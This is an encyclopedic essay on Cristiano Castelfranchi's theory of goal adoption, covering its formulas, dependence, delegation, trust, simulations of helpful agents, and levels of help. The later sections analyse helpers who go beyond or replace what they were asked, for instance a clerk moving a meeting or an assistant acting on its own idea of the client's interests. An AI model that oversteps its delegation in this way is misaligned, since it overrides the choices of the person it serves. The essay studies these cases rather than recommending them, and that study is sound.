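# Cristiano Castelfranchi's Theory of Goal Adoption

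## How an autonomous agent takes on another's goal

In goal adoption, one agent comes to have a goal because it believes that another agent has it, and keeps the goal only while that belief lasts. The concept is central to the work of Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist in Rome, who uses it to explain how help, trade and teamwork can arise among agents that act only on their own goals. An agent can be a person, a robot or a computer program. Castelfranchi built the theory partly for artificial intelligence researchers who design systems of many interacting programs (multi-agent systems), and like them, he often writes definitions as formulas.

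Castelfranchi writes on his page at Italy's Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies (ISTC-CNR) that his guiding aim is to study autonomous, goal-directed behaviour as the root of all social phenomena. Much of his work is joint. He wrote the book *Cognitive and Social Action* (1995) and several papers on norms with Rosaria Conte, and worked with Rino Falcone on trust and delegation and with Maria Miceli on values. In their introduction to *The Goals of Cognition* (2012), thirty-nine essays in his honour, the editors call the notion of goal the collection's centre of gravity. *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (Castelfranchi, 1997) treats goal adoption and delegation (relying on another agent's action in one's own plan) as basic ingredients of exchange, cooperation and organisation. More recently, Ricci, Mariani and colleagues, including Castelfranchi, have argued that people still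 need such cognitive concepts to design and control artificial agents, whatever the underlying technology.

An autonomous agent acts only on its own goals, so another agent's wish cannot move it directly. To the first agent, that wish is just a fact about the world. Yet autonomous agents spend much of their lives acting on other people's needs, requests and orders. In *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, Castelfranchi (2013) asks how a goal can be imported from outside into the system that regulates an agent's behaviour while the agent stays autonomous. Showing that helping brings the helper money or offspring would explain why helpful agents exist, but not what happens inside them.

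### Goals and goal autonomy

In *Through the Minds of the Agents*, Castelfranchi (1998) uses "goal" as the general term for all motivational representations, from needs and desires to intentions. A representation is a goal because of how the agent uses it. In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior. Integrating Behaviorist and Cognitivist Processes/Models*, Castelfranchi (2022) recalls an example from the psychologists Miller, Galanter and Pribram, in which the goal is a mental image of a nail driven into a wall. The person hammering compares the image with the nail they see, strikes while the two differ, and stops once they match.

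Goals in this broad sense need not be pleasant, so duties count. An agent can also have a goal without pursuing it, such as a sunny day, which it can only wait for. But someone must have the goal in mind. When an effect reinforces or selects the behaviour that produces it, but the agent does not have that effect in mind as an aim, Castelfranchi calls the effect a function instead. Tools have functions in a related sense, since people make and use them for particular purposes.

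For Castelfranchi, autonomy is always autonomy from someone or something, in a particular matter. *Autonomy for AGI* (Castelfranchi, 2012) distinguishes goal autonomy from freedom in how to carry out orders, which he elsewhere calls executive autonomy. A delivery robot that chooses its route and departure time, but not whether to deliver, has only executive autonomy. An agent with goal autonomy follows its own internal motives. Castelfranchi also describes such an agent as "self-interested", but *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011), a lecture to AI researchers, states that self-motivated does not mean selfish. The motive must be the agent's own, but it may be concern for somebody else.

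In the same lecture he sorts goals by where they come from. Some are built in by evolution or a designer, or written into the agent from outside. The agent learns others by imitation, by noticing accidental effects of its actions, or when a means turns into an end. It discovers others by reasoning, as when planning a trip yields the goal of buying a ticket. The remaining source is adoption, in which he includes orders, norms, free help, exchange and cooperation.

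This list is partly a criticism of the belief-desire-intention (BDI) models common in AI, in which intentions come from desires. Castelfranchi objects that duties are not desires. They come from another agent and may concern things that the agent who has to do them would never have thought of.

Orders count as adopted goals rather than imposed ones because an agent can violate an order, so it needs some motive of its own for complying. An agent has no such choice about a goal written directly into it. A programmer who stores "deliver the parcel" among a robot's fixed goals has therefore given the robot a goal that it did not adopt. The distinction is less clear for a machine whose designers have instilled a general readiness to do what its users want. In applying the list, it is probably most sensible to count the readiness as built in and each user's goal as adopted, provided that the machine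 can represent the user's goal and can decline it.

### The definition and its repair

The 2013 paper by Castelfranchi has the definition in one line, in which x is the helper X and y the beneficiary Y:

(Goal-adopt x y p) = (R-Goal x p (BEL x (Goal y p)))

In the formula, p stands for a state of affairs, such as Y's plants being alive at the end of August. (Goal y p) means that Y has p as a goal, and (BEL x (Goal y p)) means that X believes this. R-Goal stands for a relativized goal, which takes three arguments: an agent, a state of affairs, and a belief on which the goal depends. The whole right-hand side means that X has the goal that p, relative to X's belief that Y has the goal that p. In ordinary words, X wants p "since and until" Y wants it.

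The formula contains X's belief about Y's goal, not Y's actual goal, so X can adopt a goal that Y does not have. For example, someone who overwaters a friend's cactus out of kindness, mistakenly thinking the friend wants this, has still adopted what they took to be the friend's goal. Y does not need to have asked for anything, or even to know that X exists. X does not need to act, since an agent can have a goal without pursuing it.

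In a footnote, Castelfranchi points out that the formula might be too broad, because imitation could satisfy it ("Since y wants p, me too!"). Suppose a boy wants a certain football club to win the league only because he believes his elder sister wants it, and would stop wanting it if he stopped believing that. His goal fits the formula, but he does not want the win for her sake, and his wish would come true even if she never heard the result. Castelfranchi's own list of sources puts imitation under learning, so a definition of adoption should exclude it.

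His better version changes what X wants:

(Goal-adopt x y p) = (R-Goal x (OBTAIN y p) (BEL x (Goal y p)))

X's goal is now that Y achieve her goal. Castelfranchi adds that OBTAIN implies (Knows y p), which he writes out as p & (Bel y p), meaning that p is true and Y believes it. The boy no longer qualifies, because he has no goal about his sister getting anything.

The following cases, which are not Castelfranchi's, test the knowledge condition. Y leaves her books to the town library in her will. The executor X, who has no interest in the library, carries out the bequest because she wanted it. Most people would call this doing something for Y. But Y can no longer come to believe anything, so she cannot OBTAIN p in the sense just given, and X would have to hold a goal that he knows is out of reach. In Castelfranchi's later account, a goal can become an intention only if the agent does not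 judge it impossible, so the executor could not even form the intention to act for Y in this way, though executors routinely do so.

The will also raises a problem for the part that both versions share. If the dead have no goals, X's goal should have ended when Y died. A case in which Y is alive separates the two difficulties. Suppose she is ninety, has planted an avenue of oaks, and wants it to be standing in a hundred years. X, who is young, means to look after it for her sake. Y certainly has the goal and X believes she does, so only the knowledge condition fails, and it is bound to fail. That condition is therefore too strong as a general requirement, whether or not the dead have goals.

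The repair can work without Y knowing that p has come about. It excludes imitation by changing what X wants, from p to Y's getting p. OBTAIN could be read more weakly, so that it requires p to come about and thereby fulfil Y's goal, whether or not she ever hears of it. Knowledge still matters in everyday cases. On the model of the nail, Y goes on pursuing p until she notices that the world matches her goal, so a helper who posts her letter without telling her leaves her searching for it. Letting Y know is therefore part of helping well among agents who have to coordinate, but it does not seem to be part of adoption itself.

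### From belief to action and back

In an invented example that shows how the steps fit together, Y is away for August, and her neighbour X can see the plants on Y's balcony. Y has not asked X for anything.

X first has to ascribe a goal to Y. Castelfranchi calls this mind-reading and stresses that it takes more than communication. X knows how much care Y takes over the balcony, sees that it has not rained, and concludes that she wants the plants alive when she gets back. At this point X only has a belief about Y's goal and could ignore it. X adopts the goal only by making it X's own, which requires a motive, such as fondness for Y or the hope that she will feed X's cat in September.

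X then has to weigh the adopted goal against everything else X wants. In Castelfranchi's 2022 account, a goal becomes an intention once the agent has judged it possible and not about to come true by itself, has chosen it over its rivals, finds it consistent with other intentions, and has a plan or at least intends to make one. If Y's cousin already comes by every evening to water, X can keep the goal without forming an intention to water, and simply let the cousin carry on. If nobody comes, X decides to do the watering.

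In the 2011 lecture Castelfranchi draws the result as a stack of four layers, each of which motivates the one below it.

| Layer | Content | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Any of various goals, selfish or other-regarding | X is fond of Y, or hopes for a favour |
| Adoptive goal | (Obtain Y p) | Y gets what she wants |
| Adopted goal | p | The plants are alive at the end of August |
| Intention | (Do X A) | X waters the plants every evening |

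The stack shows the relation between the two formulas more clearly than the footnote does. The first formula describes the adopted goal, and the second describes the adoptive goal above it, which an imitator lacks. The stack also helps make sense of Castelfranchi's awkward claim that X comes to have the goal "just because" X believes that Y has it, although by his own account a belief without a motive cannot motivate anyone. The phrase makes sense if it means that X has no separate interest in p that would survive the loss of the belief.

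If Y phones in mid-August to say that she is giving up the balcony and will be glad to see the plants go, X no longer believes that she wants them alive. X therefore drops the goal and stops watering, though X is as fond of Y as before. After a quarrel, X would still believe that Y wants the plants alive but would no longer care whether she gets what she wants. The formula covers the phone call but not the quarrel, which has to be explained by the goal at the top of the stack. If neither happens and Y comes home to find her plants alive, the goal has been achieved and X has nothing left to do.

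The telephone call is also a practical way to tell adoption from two people happening to want the same thing. A neighbour who would keep watering because plants ought not to die had an independent goal all along. Real neighbours often have both motives, and then the formula gives a clear result only if we count two goals with the same content, one relativized and the other not.

### How others can reach an agent's goals

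If adoption depends on belief, anyone who wants to change what an agent does has to start with what it believes. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) proposed a "double filter" against influence. In his account, relevance, credibility and introspective competence secure an agent's control over its beliefs, while self-interested adoption and the indirectness of influence secure its control over its goals. Together with the definition of adoption, this means Y cannot directly place a goal in X. Y can offer X something to believe, but even if X accepts it, X will adopt the goal only if one of its existing goals gives it a reason to.

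Promises and threats cannot bring about the first of these steps. Castelfranchi calls this the "Pascal law", or the non-negotiability of beliefs. If you offer the neighbour fifty euros to water the plants, he may well do it, because he now believes that watering will bring him fifty euros. But if you offer him the same sum to believe that the plants are plastic, he can at most say that he believes it, because the money gives him a reason to want the belief but no evidence that it is true.

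An agent can be paid to act as if it believed something, and acting that way may in time lead it to believe. Pascal advised people who could not believe to do this, and Castelfranchi takes the advice seriously as psychology, because when an action succeeds, the success reinforces the assumptions behind it without any reasoning. The law that belief cannot be bought therefore seems to hold only for buying it directly.

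Any agent that adopts goals based on its beliefs about what others want can be manipulated by lies. Checking whether claims are credible does not protect it from a convincing lie. For example, a stranger who convinces a man that his neighbour wants the balcony cleared can get him to throw out the neighbour's plants out of goodwill. Perhaps for this reason, Castelfranchi lists "autonomy in believing" alongside goal autonomy. An agent with autonomy in believing has independent sources of information and can resist wrong suggestions.

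### Cups, tables and other adopters

Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, allow things without minds to adopt goals. In their hierarchy, entities have attributes, objects are entities that can do something, agents are objects with goals, and autonomous agents are agents with motivations, such as hunger or greed, from which they generate their own goals. A cup on a desk is an object. When Anne keeps her tea in it, the cup adopts her goal of storing liquid and so becomes her agent. Luck and d'Inverno concede that a table holding up a computer may not actually possess the goal of doing so, but for their purposes it is enough that an observer can ascribe the goal to it.

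In their formal system, the adopter adds the new goals to its existing set, and its abilities stay the same. Releasing it from a goal removes that goal from the set, so a cup that serves as both vase and paperweight becomes a mere object again once nobody needs it for either purpose. If Anne is using the cup as a paperweight and Bill wants it for tea, he can try to share it, persuade her to release it, or take it and risk a quarrel. Unlike the cup, Bill can refuse a goal, so Anne has to persuade him if she wants help moving a table. He adopts her goal only if no other set of goals he knows of would serve his motivations better.

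By Castelfranchi's definition, the cup adopts no goal, because it has no beliefs about Anne or anything else, and storing tea is its function. Luck and d'Inverno use "adopt" more broadly, so the term covers the cup too. This lets a designer record in a single notation what every person, program and object in a system is currently serving, and see that a new use of the cup or of Bill may clash with an existing one. For the cup, however, "adopts Anne's goal" means no more than "Anne is using it".

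The two accounts are closer on autonomous agents, since Luck and d'Inverno restrict adoption by these agents to goals that they have recognised in others and take on voluntarily. However, their formal rule compares motivational benefits without including whose goal it was. Castelfranchi's formula ties the goal to Y but does not specify when X will find adoption worthwhile. This difference matters if Anne decides she no longer wants the table moved. In Luck and d'Inverno's system, Bill drops an adopted goal when doing so best serves his motivations, for instance because Anne has broken up some arrangement that mattered to him. Her change of mind stops him only if it changes what serves his motivations best. Under Castelfranchi's definition, Bill loses the goal as soon as he learns that she has changed her mind.

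Luck and d'Inverno also consider an admittedly unlikely case in which Anne incapacitates Bill and lays him by the door to keep out the draught. They allow that one could ascribe to Bill the goal of keeping the draught out, but they call this "engagement" and reserve "cooperation" for what he does willingly. For Castelfranchi this would not be adoption, because Bill has not made Anne's goal his own, even if he has worked out what she wants.

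## Why agents adopt goals: altruism, exchange and cooperation

The definition of adoption does not specify why X would serve Y's goal, but Castelfranchi distinguishes three kinds of motive. In terminal or altruistic adoption, which he thinks is rare, X seeks no further personal advantage. In instrumental adoption, X serves Y's goal as a means to a private goal, as a shopkeeper does. In cooperative adoption, X serves it as a means to a goal they share and that neither can reach without the other.

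Castelfranchi takes his example of instrumental adoption from Adam Smith, who wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, not to their benevolence. Castelfranchi agrees, but adds that the baker can serve his own interest only by working out what the customer wants and providing it. The baker may be indifferent to the customer's wish for rye bread, or even dislike it, but he still makes it his goal that she gets rye bread, because then she will pay. Adoption is therefore not the same as benevolence, and a theory that equated them would leave out most commerce.

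The baker's goal depends on more beliefs than the one in the definition. He stops baking the rye loaf if he learns that the customer no longer wants it, but also if he learns that she has no money. If he learns that she will pay whether or not she gets the loaf, he no longer has a reason to care about her getting it.

An expected reward does not by itself make adoption instrumental. In the 2011 lecture, Castelfranchi separates results that an agent merely expects from results that motivate the agent. The motivating results include the starting motive, which sets the agent looking for something to do, and additional goals without which the agent would not have chosen the action. Suppose X offers to drive Y to the airport out of fondness and expects to enjoy the drive, but would have refused if the route did not pass a shop he wanted to visit. Fondness is the starting motive, the shop is an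 additional goal, and the enjoyment is expected but does not motivate him. X's help is not purely altruistic, since he needed a private advantage to agree, but the shop alone would not have led him to offer. Castelfranchi's labels are probably better applied to motives than to whole acts of help.

### What it means to depend on someone

Exchange and cooperation both presuppose that agents need each other. Miceli and Cesta (1993), in *Strategic Social Planning*, use a definition of this need that they had worked out with Castelfranchi. With Y as the agent in need, it reads:

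(S-DEP y x a p) = (GOAL y p) ∧ ¬(CANDO y a) ∧ (CANDO x a) ∧ ((DONE-BY x a) → (EVENTUALLY p))

Y depends on X for an action a to achieve p if Y has the goal p but cannot do a, X can do a, and p will come about if X does a.

The formula mentions only one action, so it can count Y as dependent on X even when Y has another way to reach her goal. Suppose Y wants to get a letter across a lake. She cannot swim but has a boat, and X can swim. By the formula, Y depends on X for swimming, though she can row. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, define power relative to a task, which is an action paired with a goal. They say that Y objectively depends on X when Y lacks the power for one of her tasks and X has it. They also allow the action to stay unspecified, in which case Y has the power if she can reach the goal in any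 way, so the rower does not depend on the swimmer. However, they also count Y as dependent when her own means are merely less convenient than X's. This helps explain why people buy bread they could bake, but it makes dependence a matter of degree.

Objective dependence can exist without anyone knowing about it, but agents act on the dependence they believe in. They may therefore rely on someone who cannot help, or ask for help they do not need. Falcone and Castelfranchi even deny that an agent really has a power it does not know about, since it would never decide to use it.

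Two agents may depend on each other for different goals or for the same goal. The first case, reciprocal dependence, gives them a reason to trade. The second, mutual dependence, gives them a reason to cooperate in the strict sense once both know about it.

*DEPINT* (Sichman, 1998) builds these relations into a working multi-agent system and illustrates them with an imaginary research laboratory. A telecommunications expert has to review a paper on signal processing, and a signal-processing expert has to review one on telecommunications. Each can do only the other's review, so they swap. A third researcher can write a paper on multi-agent systems but cannot typeset it. A junior colleague wants the same paper and can typeset, but has no plan for producing it. By Sichman's definitions, the third researcher can infer a mutual dependence between them, but the junior colleague cannot infer it from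 his own plans.

Sichman's agents do not help each other automatically. When an agent looks for a partner, it prefers mutual to reciprocal dependence, because when the two share a goal, it does not risk helping a partner that fails to return the favour. It also prefers partners that can already see the dependence from their own plans, because it does not have to convince them of it.

### John, Carol and the e-mail server

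Y needs to find an agent who is both able and willing to help. Miceli and Cesta designed a planner, CogAgent, that looks for willingness in three ways. In their example, the e-mail server at a research centre is down. John (Y) wants to send a message but cannot reset the server, and Carol (X) can.

John may first check whether Carol is going to reset the server anyway. He might know that she is one of its competent users, who generally do this, or he might see her walking to the server room after her director has spoken to her. In either case he only has to wait. Miceli and Cesta call this exploitation. It involves no adoption, because Carol acts on a goal she already has.

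If Carol has no such plans, John can appeal to her benevolence. He lets her know that he has a goal he cannot achieve alone and counts on her to adopt it.

His remaining option is to make the dependence mutual. John knows ancient Greek, and Carol, who does not, needs a translation for an exam. For an exchange to work, Carol has to believe that she depends on John and that resetting the server is a way to get her translation. John creates this link between two unrelated tasks by promising to translate if she resets the server, or by threatening not to if she does not. The two favours must also be roughly comparable in value and cost, a condition Miceli and Cesta leave for later work.

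The choice between these strategies depends on John's other goals. An exploiter wants to hide his need, either to save face or to avoid owing anything. He might persuade Carol that resetting the server is in her own interest and that he is only thinking of her. A benevolence-seeker reveals his need and may exaggerate his helplessness. He will owe something in return, but with no deadline, and gratitude may be enough. Someone who offers an exchange gives up more, but he restores the balance of power that he upset by admitting he needed help.

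### Benevolence without a motive

Miceli and Cesta define benevolence as follows, again with X as the helper:

(BENEVOLENT x y p) = (BEL x (GOAL y p)) → (EVENTUALLY (GOAL x p))

That is, if X believes that Y has the goal p, X will come to have it too. The formula doesn't specify X's reasons. Carol satisfies it whether she is fond of John, owes him a favour, or resets the server because it is her job. Miceli and Cesta name roles and norms, including the norm of returning favours, as the two general sources of benevolence between groups of agents. Smith's baker also satisfies the formula, as long as he reliably serves his customers. Smith and Castelfranchi mean benevolence in the ordinary, warmer sense when they deny it to the baker and claim that adoption is not benevolence.

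Mohamed and Huhns (1998), in *Benevolent Agents*, use a definition closer to the ordinary sense of benevolence. Their benevolent agent helps without having to and without immediate reward, like a driver who stops to drag a mattress off the road. Carol would not qualify if she were only doing her job. But Mohamed and Huhns accept that the driver may hope for similar treatment from others one day, so a benevolent agent in their sense need not be altruistic either.

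The formula also does not require an agent to have a goal because she believes the other agent has it, as adoption does. Suppose Carol wants the server to work for her own reasons, and would want this whatever John wanted. Whenever she believes that John has this goal, she has it too, so she counts as benevolent towards him. But she has not adopted his goal, and John could treat her as someone to exploit. The formula would exclude her if it made her goal conditional on her belief about his, as the definition of adoption does.

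### When cheating pays

Castelfranchi distinguishes cooperation from instrumental adoption, even though the cooperator also has something to gain. He argues that it is rational to try to cheat the other in an exchange, but self-defeating in strict cooperation.

To check this with invented numbers, suppose an agent gains 5 from its partner's act or the joint goal and loses 2 by performing its own act. The table shows the agent's net result.

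| Situation | Agent does its share | Agent withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| One-off exchange, partner delivers | 3 | 5 |
| One-off exchange, partner cheats | −2 | 0 |
| Joint task that needs both, partner works | 3 | 0 |
| Joint task that needs both, partner shirks | −2 | 0 |
| Task that needs any two of three, both others work | 3 | 5 |
| Task that needs any two of three, one other works | 3 | 0 |

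In the one-off exchange, the agent does better by cheating, whether or not its partner cheats. In the joint task, as Castelfranchi expects, it does better by working if its partner works. But if its partner shirks, it loses 2 by working and nothing by staying at home. Strict cooperation therefore removes the incentive to cheat a reliable partner, but an agent still has to be confident that its partner is reliable.

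Cheating is self-defeating only when every agent's contribution is necessary. If any two of three agents can do the job and two are already working, the third gets the goal's full value of 5 by doing nothing. All three have the same goal and none can reach it alone, but each needs only one of the other two, so none is indispensable. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this OR-dependence and distinguish it from AND-dependence, in which an agent needs all of several others. Sichman's rule of preferring partners with a common goal also needs the qualification that every contribution is necessary. For cheating to be self-defeating, the goal must also be worth more to the agent than its own share of the work. If the agent valued the goal at 5 but the effort of its share at 6, it would do better to give up the goal than to cooperate.

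Castelfranchi's claim about exchange also needs qualifying, because it is most secure when the partners will not meet again. If a cheated partner refuses to deal again, the cheat gets 5 once and then nothing, while an honest agent gets 6 over two rounds. If the number of rounds is known, however, the temptation to cheat returns in the last one.

The table takes dependence from one approach and payoffs from another, though researchers on multi-agent systems often present the two approaches as alternatives. *Dependence in games and dependence games* joins them formally by defining dependence through the game-theoretic notions of best response and dominant strategy (a choice that is best whatever the others do). With this definition, one can characterise reciprocity in a game's outcomes and describe games in which coalitions can force an outcome only if their members depend on one another reciprocally.

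### Trust and shared intention

Castelfranchi holds that trust involves beliefs about the other agent, a willingness to rely on it that leaves one vulnerable, and the act of relying. The beliefs can concern any motive that would lead the other agent to adopt one's goal. Y may leave her keys with a neighbour because she counts on his affection, buy bread because she counts on the baker's interest in money, and expect a seat on the bus because she counts on a norm. Only some of these cases involve a return favour, and in 2008 Castelfranchi rejected the view, common in economics, that trust is the expectation that the other side will reciprocate. In the joint task above, neither agent is repaying the other, but each has to trust the other to want the result enough to work for it.

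In cooperation, both agents want p from the start, and each adopts the other's goal of doing their part in reaching it. If X and Y are rowing a boat that needs two rowers, X wants Y to manage her stroke, and will slow down or pass her some water to help her keep going. In Castelfranchi's account, X adopts Y's goal partly because Y relies on X and partly because X relies on what Y does.

Tummolini (2014), in *Making our ends meet*, bases an account of shared intention on such mutual adoption. He argues that collaborators need to represent everyone's goals, including their own, from a third-person perspective, in addition to the mind-reading that is usually thought to be their main requirement. If X and Y are rowing together, X then treats "Y wants to keep her stroke" and "X wants to keep his" as facts of the same kind, and can aim at Y's success as well as his own. Tummolini argues that this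 ability makes goal adoption possible. When several agents share an intention, each has one intention in favour of the joint action and another in favour of reasoning about it jointly, from that third-person perspective. Shared intention therefore involves more than mutual dependence, which only gives two agents a reason to work together. Two rowers could know that they need each other and still each plan only their own strokes.

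### Does "self-interested" mean selfish?

In the 1995 chapter on autonomy, Castelfranchi lists "self-interested goal adoption" among the guarantees of an agent's control over its own goals. In later texts he accepts that adoption is sometimes altruistic. If "self-interested" means selfish, these positions conflict, because helping someone without expecting any benefit would mean losing control of one's own goals.

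They are compatible if the phrase requires only that the motive be X's own, since concern for Y can be such a motive. Castelfranchi's definition of altruistic adoption allows this, because it excludes higher goals that are "personal (non-adoptive)" but not those that are themselves adoptive. The chain of motives has to end somewhere, presumably in a concern that X has by nature or upbringing and holds for its own sake.

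This arguably makes the postulate nearly empty, since almost any voluntary act serves some goal of the agent's, but the postulate still has consequences for design. A programmer could turn Miceli and Cesta's formula for benevolence into a fixed rule, so that a program acquires every goal it detects in its user. The program would then adopt these goals regardless of its own, and anyone who could make it believe that its user had a goal could give it that goal. The postulate forbids such a rule but still permits benevolence. David, Sichman and Coelho (1999) describe a similar design in *On being responsible*, with one principle for adopting the goals of agents one depends on and another for adopting goals out of benevolence as an end in itself. Under both, the agent "may" adopt the goal but does not have to, and an adopted goal leads to action through the same basic principle as any other goal.

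David and colleagues also give a reason to distinguish having one's own motives from maximising one's gains. Companies sometimes spend heavily on a newspaper solely for prestige, and an observer who looked only for profit would miss the goal that explains the purchase. Similarly, in altruistic adoption, X's concern for Y explains why X waters Y's plants, even though one can always assign a number to that concern and say that X maximises it. The broader reading of "self-interested" is therefore better, although "self-motivated", the term in the 2011 lecture, would have caused less confusion.

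### Simulated helpers

In *Coexisting agents*, Cesta and Miceli (2001) tested whether a willingness to help strangers ruins those who have it. They simulated populations of programs, or agents, with fixed attitudes to helping. Each agent had to carry out its own task, though others could make it easier. "Social" agents asked for help and gave it, self-sufficient agents did neither, and exploiters asked for help without giving it. The social attitude was more useful than self-sufficiency, and social agents could tolerate exploiters among them. The social attitude also worked well when the experimenters made giving help riskier, though the danger from exploiters depended on their strategy and the conditions.

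Mohamed and Huhns summarise an earlier study by Cesta, Miceli and Rizzo (1996) in which the social agents helped unconditionally. The main danger to such a society was the lack of any filter against exploiters, more than the exploiters themselves.

Mohamed and Huhns also ran their own simulations, in which agents carried boxes across a grid to a target. Benevolent agents cleared away boxes that blocked their path, while the others went round them. In a layout where boxes completely blocked the way, the benevolent group finished in 308 moves and the other group never finished. Mohamed and Huhns concede that clearing the path was hardly optional there. When there was a way round and 31 boxes to deliver, the benevolent groups averaged about 435 moves over three runs, against about 577 for the others. With only three agents and 21 boxes, the benevolent groups needed slightly more moves on average,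 about 245 against 219, though the runs overlapped. Perhaps too few other agents came along to use the cleared paths.

None of these programs chose its attitude, so the results show which attitudes work well, not why agents help. But they are relevant to the postulate of self-interested adoption. An agent that adopts a goal only when it has a motive of its own can refuse an exploiter, but it may not, since an agent that cares about everybody has a motive to help exploiters too. To screen out exploiters, an agent also needs information about the other agent. Mohamed and Huhns describe experiments by Sen in which agents helped only those who had helped them before or could do so later. In the long run, these agents did better than selfish ones.

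## How far a helper should go beyond the request

An agent that has a motive to help still has to decide exactly what to do. Suppose Y asks her assistant X to book the 9:00 train to a meeting in another city. X could simply book it, but X may know that this train often arrives late, or that Y has forgotten a hospital appointment that morning. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Falcone and Castelfranchi classified the possible responses by comparing the task that Y delegates with the task that X adopts.

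### Delegation and its kinds

Y delegates when she needs or likes an action of X's and includes it in her own plan. X usually adopts an action in that plan, though Y may have only a need and no plan. Falcone and Castelfranchi write the task as a pair τ = (α, g) of action and goal. In the example, α is booking the 9:00, and g is that Y has a seat on a train that gets her to the meeting on time. Delegating an action also means delegating some result of it, and delegating a result means delegating at least one action that leads to it, even if Y does not know which.

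In weak delegation, Y exploits what X is going to do anyway, without any request or agreement, as John does when he waits for Carol to reset the server. Y believes that X can and will do the task in time, and she prefers that X do it. Once she decides to rely on X, she acquires the goal of not doing it herself.

Strict delegation rests on an agreement. X knows that Y is relying on X and accepts the task, and Y knows that X has taken it on and accepts the help. Strict delegation and strict adoption therefore imply each other, and Falcone and Castelfranchi treat them as one relation, which they call a contract. After the agreement, both agents believe, and believe that the other believes, that X is committed to Y and intends to do the task. Both also believe that Y does not intend to do it herself. So if X decides that something else would be better and doesn't tell Y, neither of them will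 do the task.

Y can specify the task more or less fully. "Book me a seat on the 9:00" is close to pure executive delegation, in which X only carries out the stated action. "Get me to the meeting by eleven" is open delegation, because Y states a result and leaves the plan to X. Y can also let X judge whether to act at all, as in "book a train if I turn out to need one". Y may delegate openly because she lacks time or skill, but also because she often cannot specify fully a task that calls for local and recent knowledge, such as today's delays. Falcone and Castelfranchi hold that delegation to an autonomous agent is always open to some degree, since the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions.

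Somebody may also have to check the result. Y can do this herself, leave it to X or a third agent, or skip it. X's autonomy in the task grows as Y specifies less, checks less, and leaves more decisions to X.

### Five levels of help

| Level | What X adopts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly the delegated task | X books the 9:00 |
| Over-help | The task and more, within Y's plan | X books the 9:00 and a taxi from the station to the meeting |
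| Critical help | The relevant results, by a different plan | X books the 8:30, because the 9:00 often arrives late |
| Critical over-help | More than the task, by a different plan | X books the 8:30 and the taxi |
| Hyper-critical help | A goal or interest that Y overlooked, in place of the task | X books no train and arranges for Y to join by video, so that she can keep her hospital appointment |

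The later list in *Redefining User Expectations* (Cantucci, Falcone and Marini, 2023) also includes sub-help, in which X achieves only part of the task, for instance by booking a seat only as far as the station where Y has to change.

The level of help depends as much on what Y delegated as on what X does. If Y had said "get me to the meeting by eleven", booking the 8:30 would be literal help. A client who expects her assistant to know more than she does can therefore avoid some disagreements by delegating results instead of actions. To give critical help, X must also know which results are relevant, and therefore why Y wanted the 9:00.

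Falcone and Castelfranchi see a trade-off in which a more intelligent and autonomous helper obeys less quickly and passively, and is more likely to do something other than what Y expected. They argue for this without measuring it, and it probably holds more for discretion than for ability. A very capable assistant can still book the 9:00 when told to, and may understand a vague request better than a less capable one would. Its ability makes it less predictable mainly when Y has left it a choice, because it can think of more alternatives.

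Giving X less discretion can also make its help less useful. In *Artificial social intelligence*, Conte (1999) asks what use an assistant is if it turns to its user at every step. She saw a paradox in the software assistants of the time, because applications required more autonomy but designers responded to the resulting problems by reducing it.

### Conflicts between well-meaning agents

Most departures from a request cause no trouble, because X means to help and Y expects some initiative. But sometimes Y objects even though X had only her good in mind. Falcone and Castelfranchi call these cases collaborative conflicts.

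Some problems arise because X's initiative disrupts a plan that involves other people. If Y has arranged to go through her slides with a colleague on the 9:00, the 8:30 gets her to the meeting on time but unprepared. This is likely when Y delegates only part of her plan and lets X decide how to do that part. X may then know nothing about the rest of the plan, and Y may not know how X is handling the delegated part.

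Y and X may also disagree about what an action will achieve. X books the 8:30 train because it is more punctual, but Y knows that engineering works will stop it short of her station. X may also overstep their role. A travel clerk who gets the meeting moved to the afternoon may have solved Y's problem, but Y can still object that this was not the clerk's decision.

Whether she does object depends largely on what Falcone and Castelfranchi call entitlement. By delegating a task, Y entitles X to pursue it when it is common knowledge between them that she is committed not to oppose this or be surprised by it. This definition covers only the delegated task, but the higher levels of help go beyond that task or replace it. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore add that Y normally entitles X to deeper help as well, explicitly or implicitly. This is plausible for the taxi, which Y would have needed anyway.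 It is less plausible for hyper-critical help, because Y can hardly have agreed in advance that X should serve a goal she was not thinking of. At most, she can agree to a kind of initiative, for example by telling X to sort out any clashes in her diary. Entitlement also settles only the question of role, so Y may have welcomed X's initiative in general and still arrive without having gone through her slides.

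Cantucci and Falcone, in *A Cognitive Approach to Model Intelligent Collaboration in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe such conflicts from a robot user's point of view. They imagine a museum visitor who wears sensors and asks to see a famous Picasso. The Picasso has a long queue and she likes the Italian Renaissance, so the robot suggests Michelangelo's room instead. It might also recommend a stop at the bar because her blood sugar is low, or call a doctor because her heartbeat is dangerously abnormal. The visitor may misunderstand what the robot is doing, doubt that it is acting for her benefit, find its behaviour unacceptable, or deny that it has the right to make such proposals.

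Cantucci and Falcone want the robot to explain its reasons. An explanation can clear up a misunderstanding and may remove a doubt. It helps less when a visitor understands the robot but thinks it should not involve itself with her blood sugar.

### Who judges what is good for the client

Hyper-critical help is hard to fit to the definition of adoption. If Y has only forgotten her hospital appointment, she still has the goal of keeping it, and X can adopt that goal. But Falcone and Castelfranchi also allow X to adopt Y's interests. According to CartaBinaria's *Lesson 1_Castelfranchi*, student notes on an undated lecture, Castelfranchi defined interests as what is better for a person and her goals, whether or not she understands or pursues it. Y can therefore have an interest without the matching goal.

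Suppose there is no appointment, but X thinks that Y is exhausted and should stay at home. Y does not have the goal of staying at home, so X cannot adopt it. X can adopt a higher goal that she does have, such as staying healthy, and conclude that a day at home would serve it. If she has no such goal either, X is acting on X's own idea of how she should live, which is not adoption.

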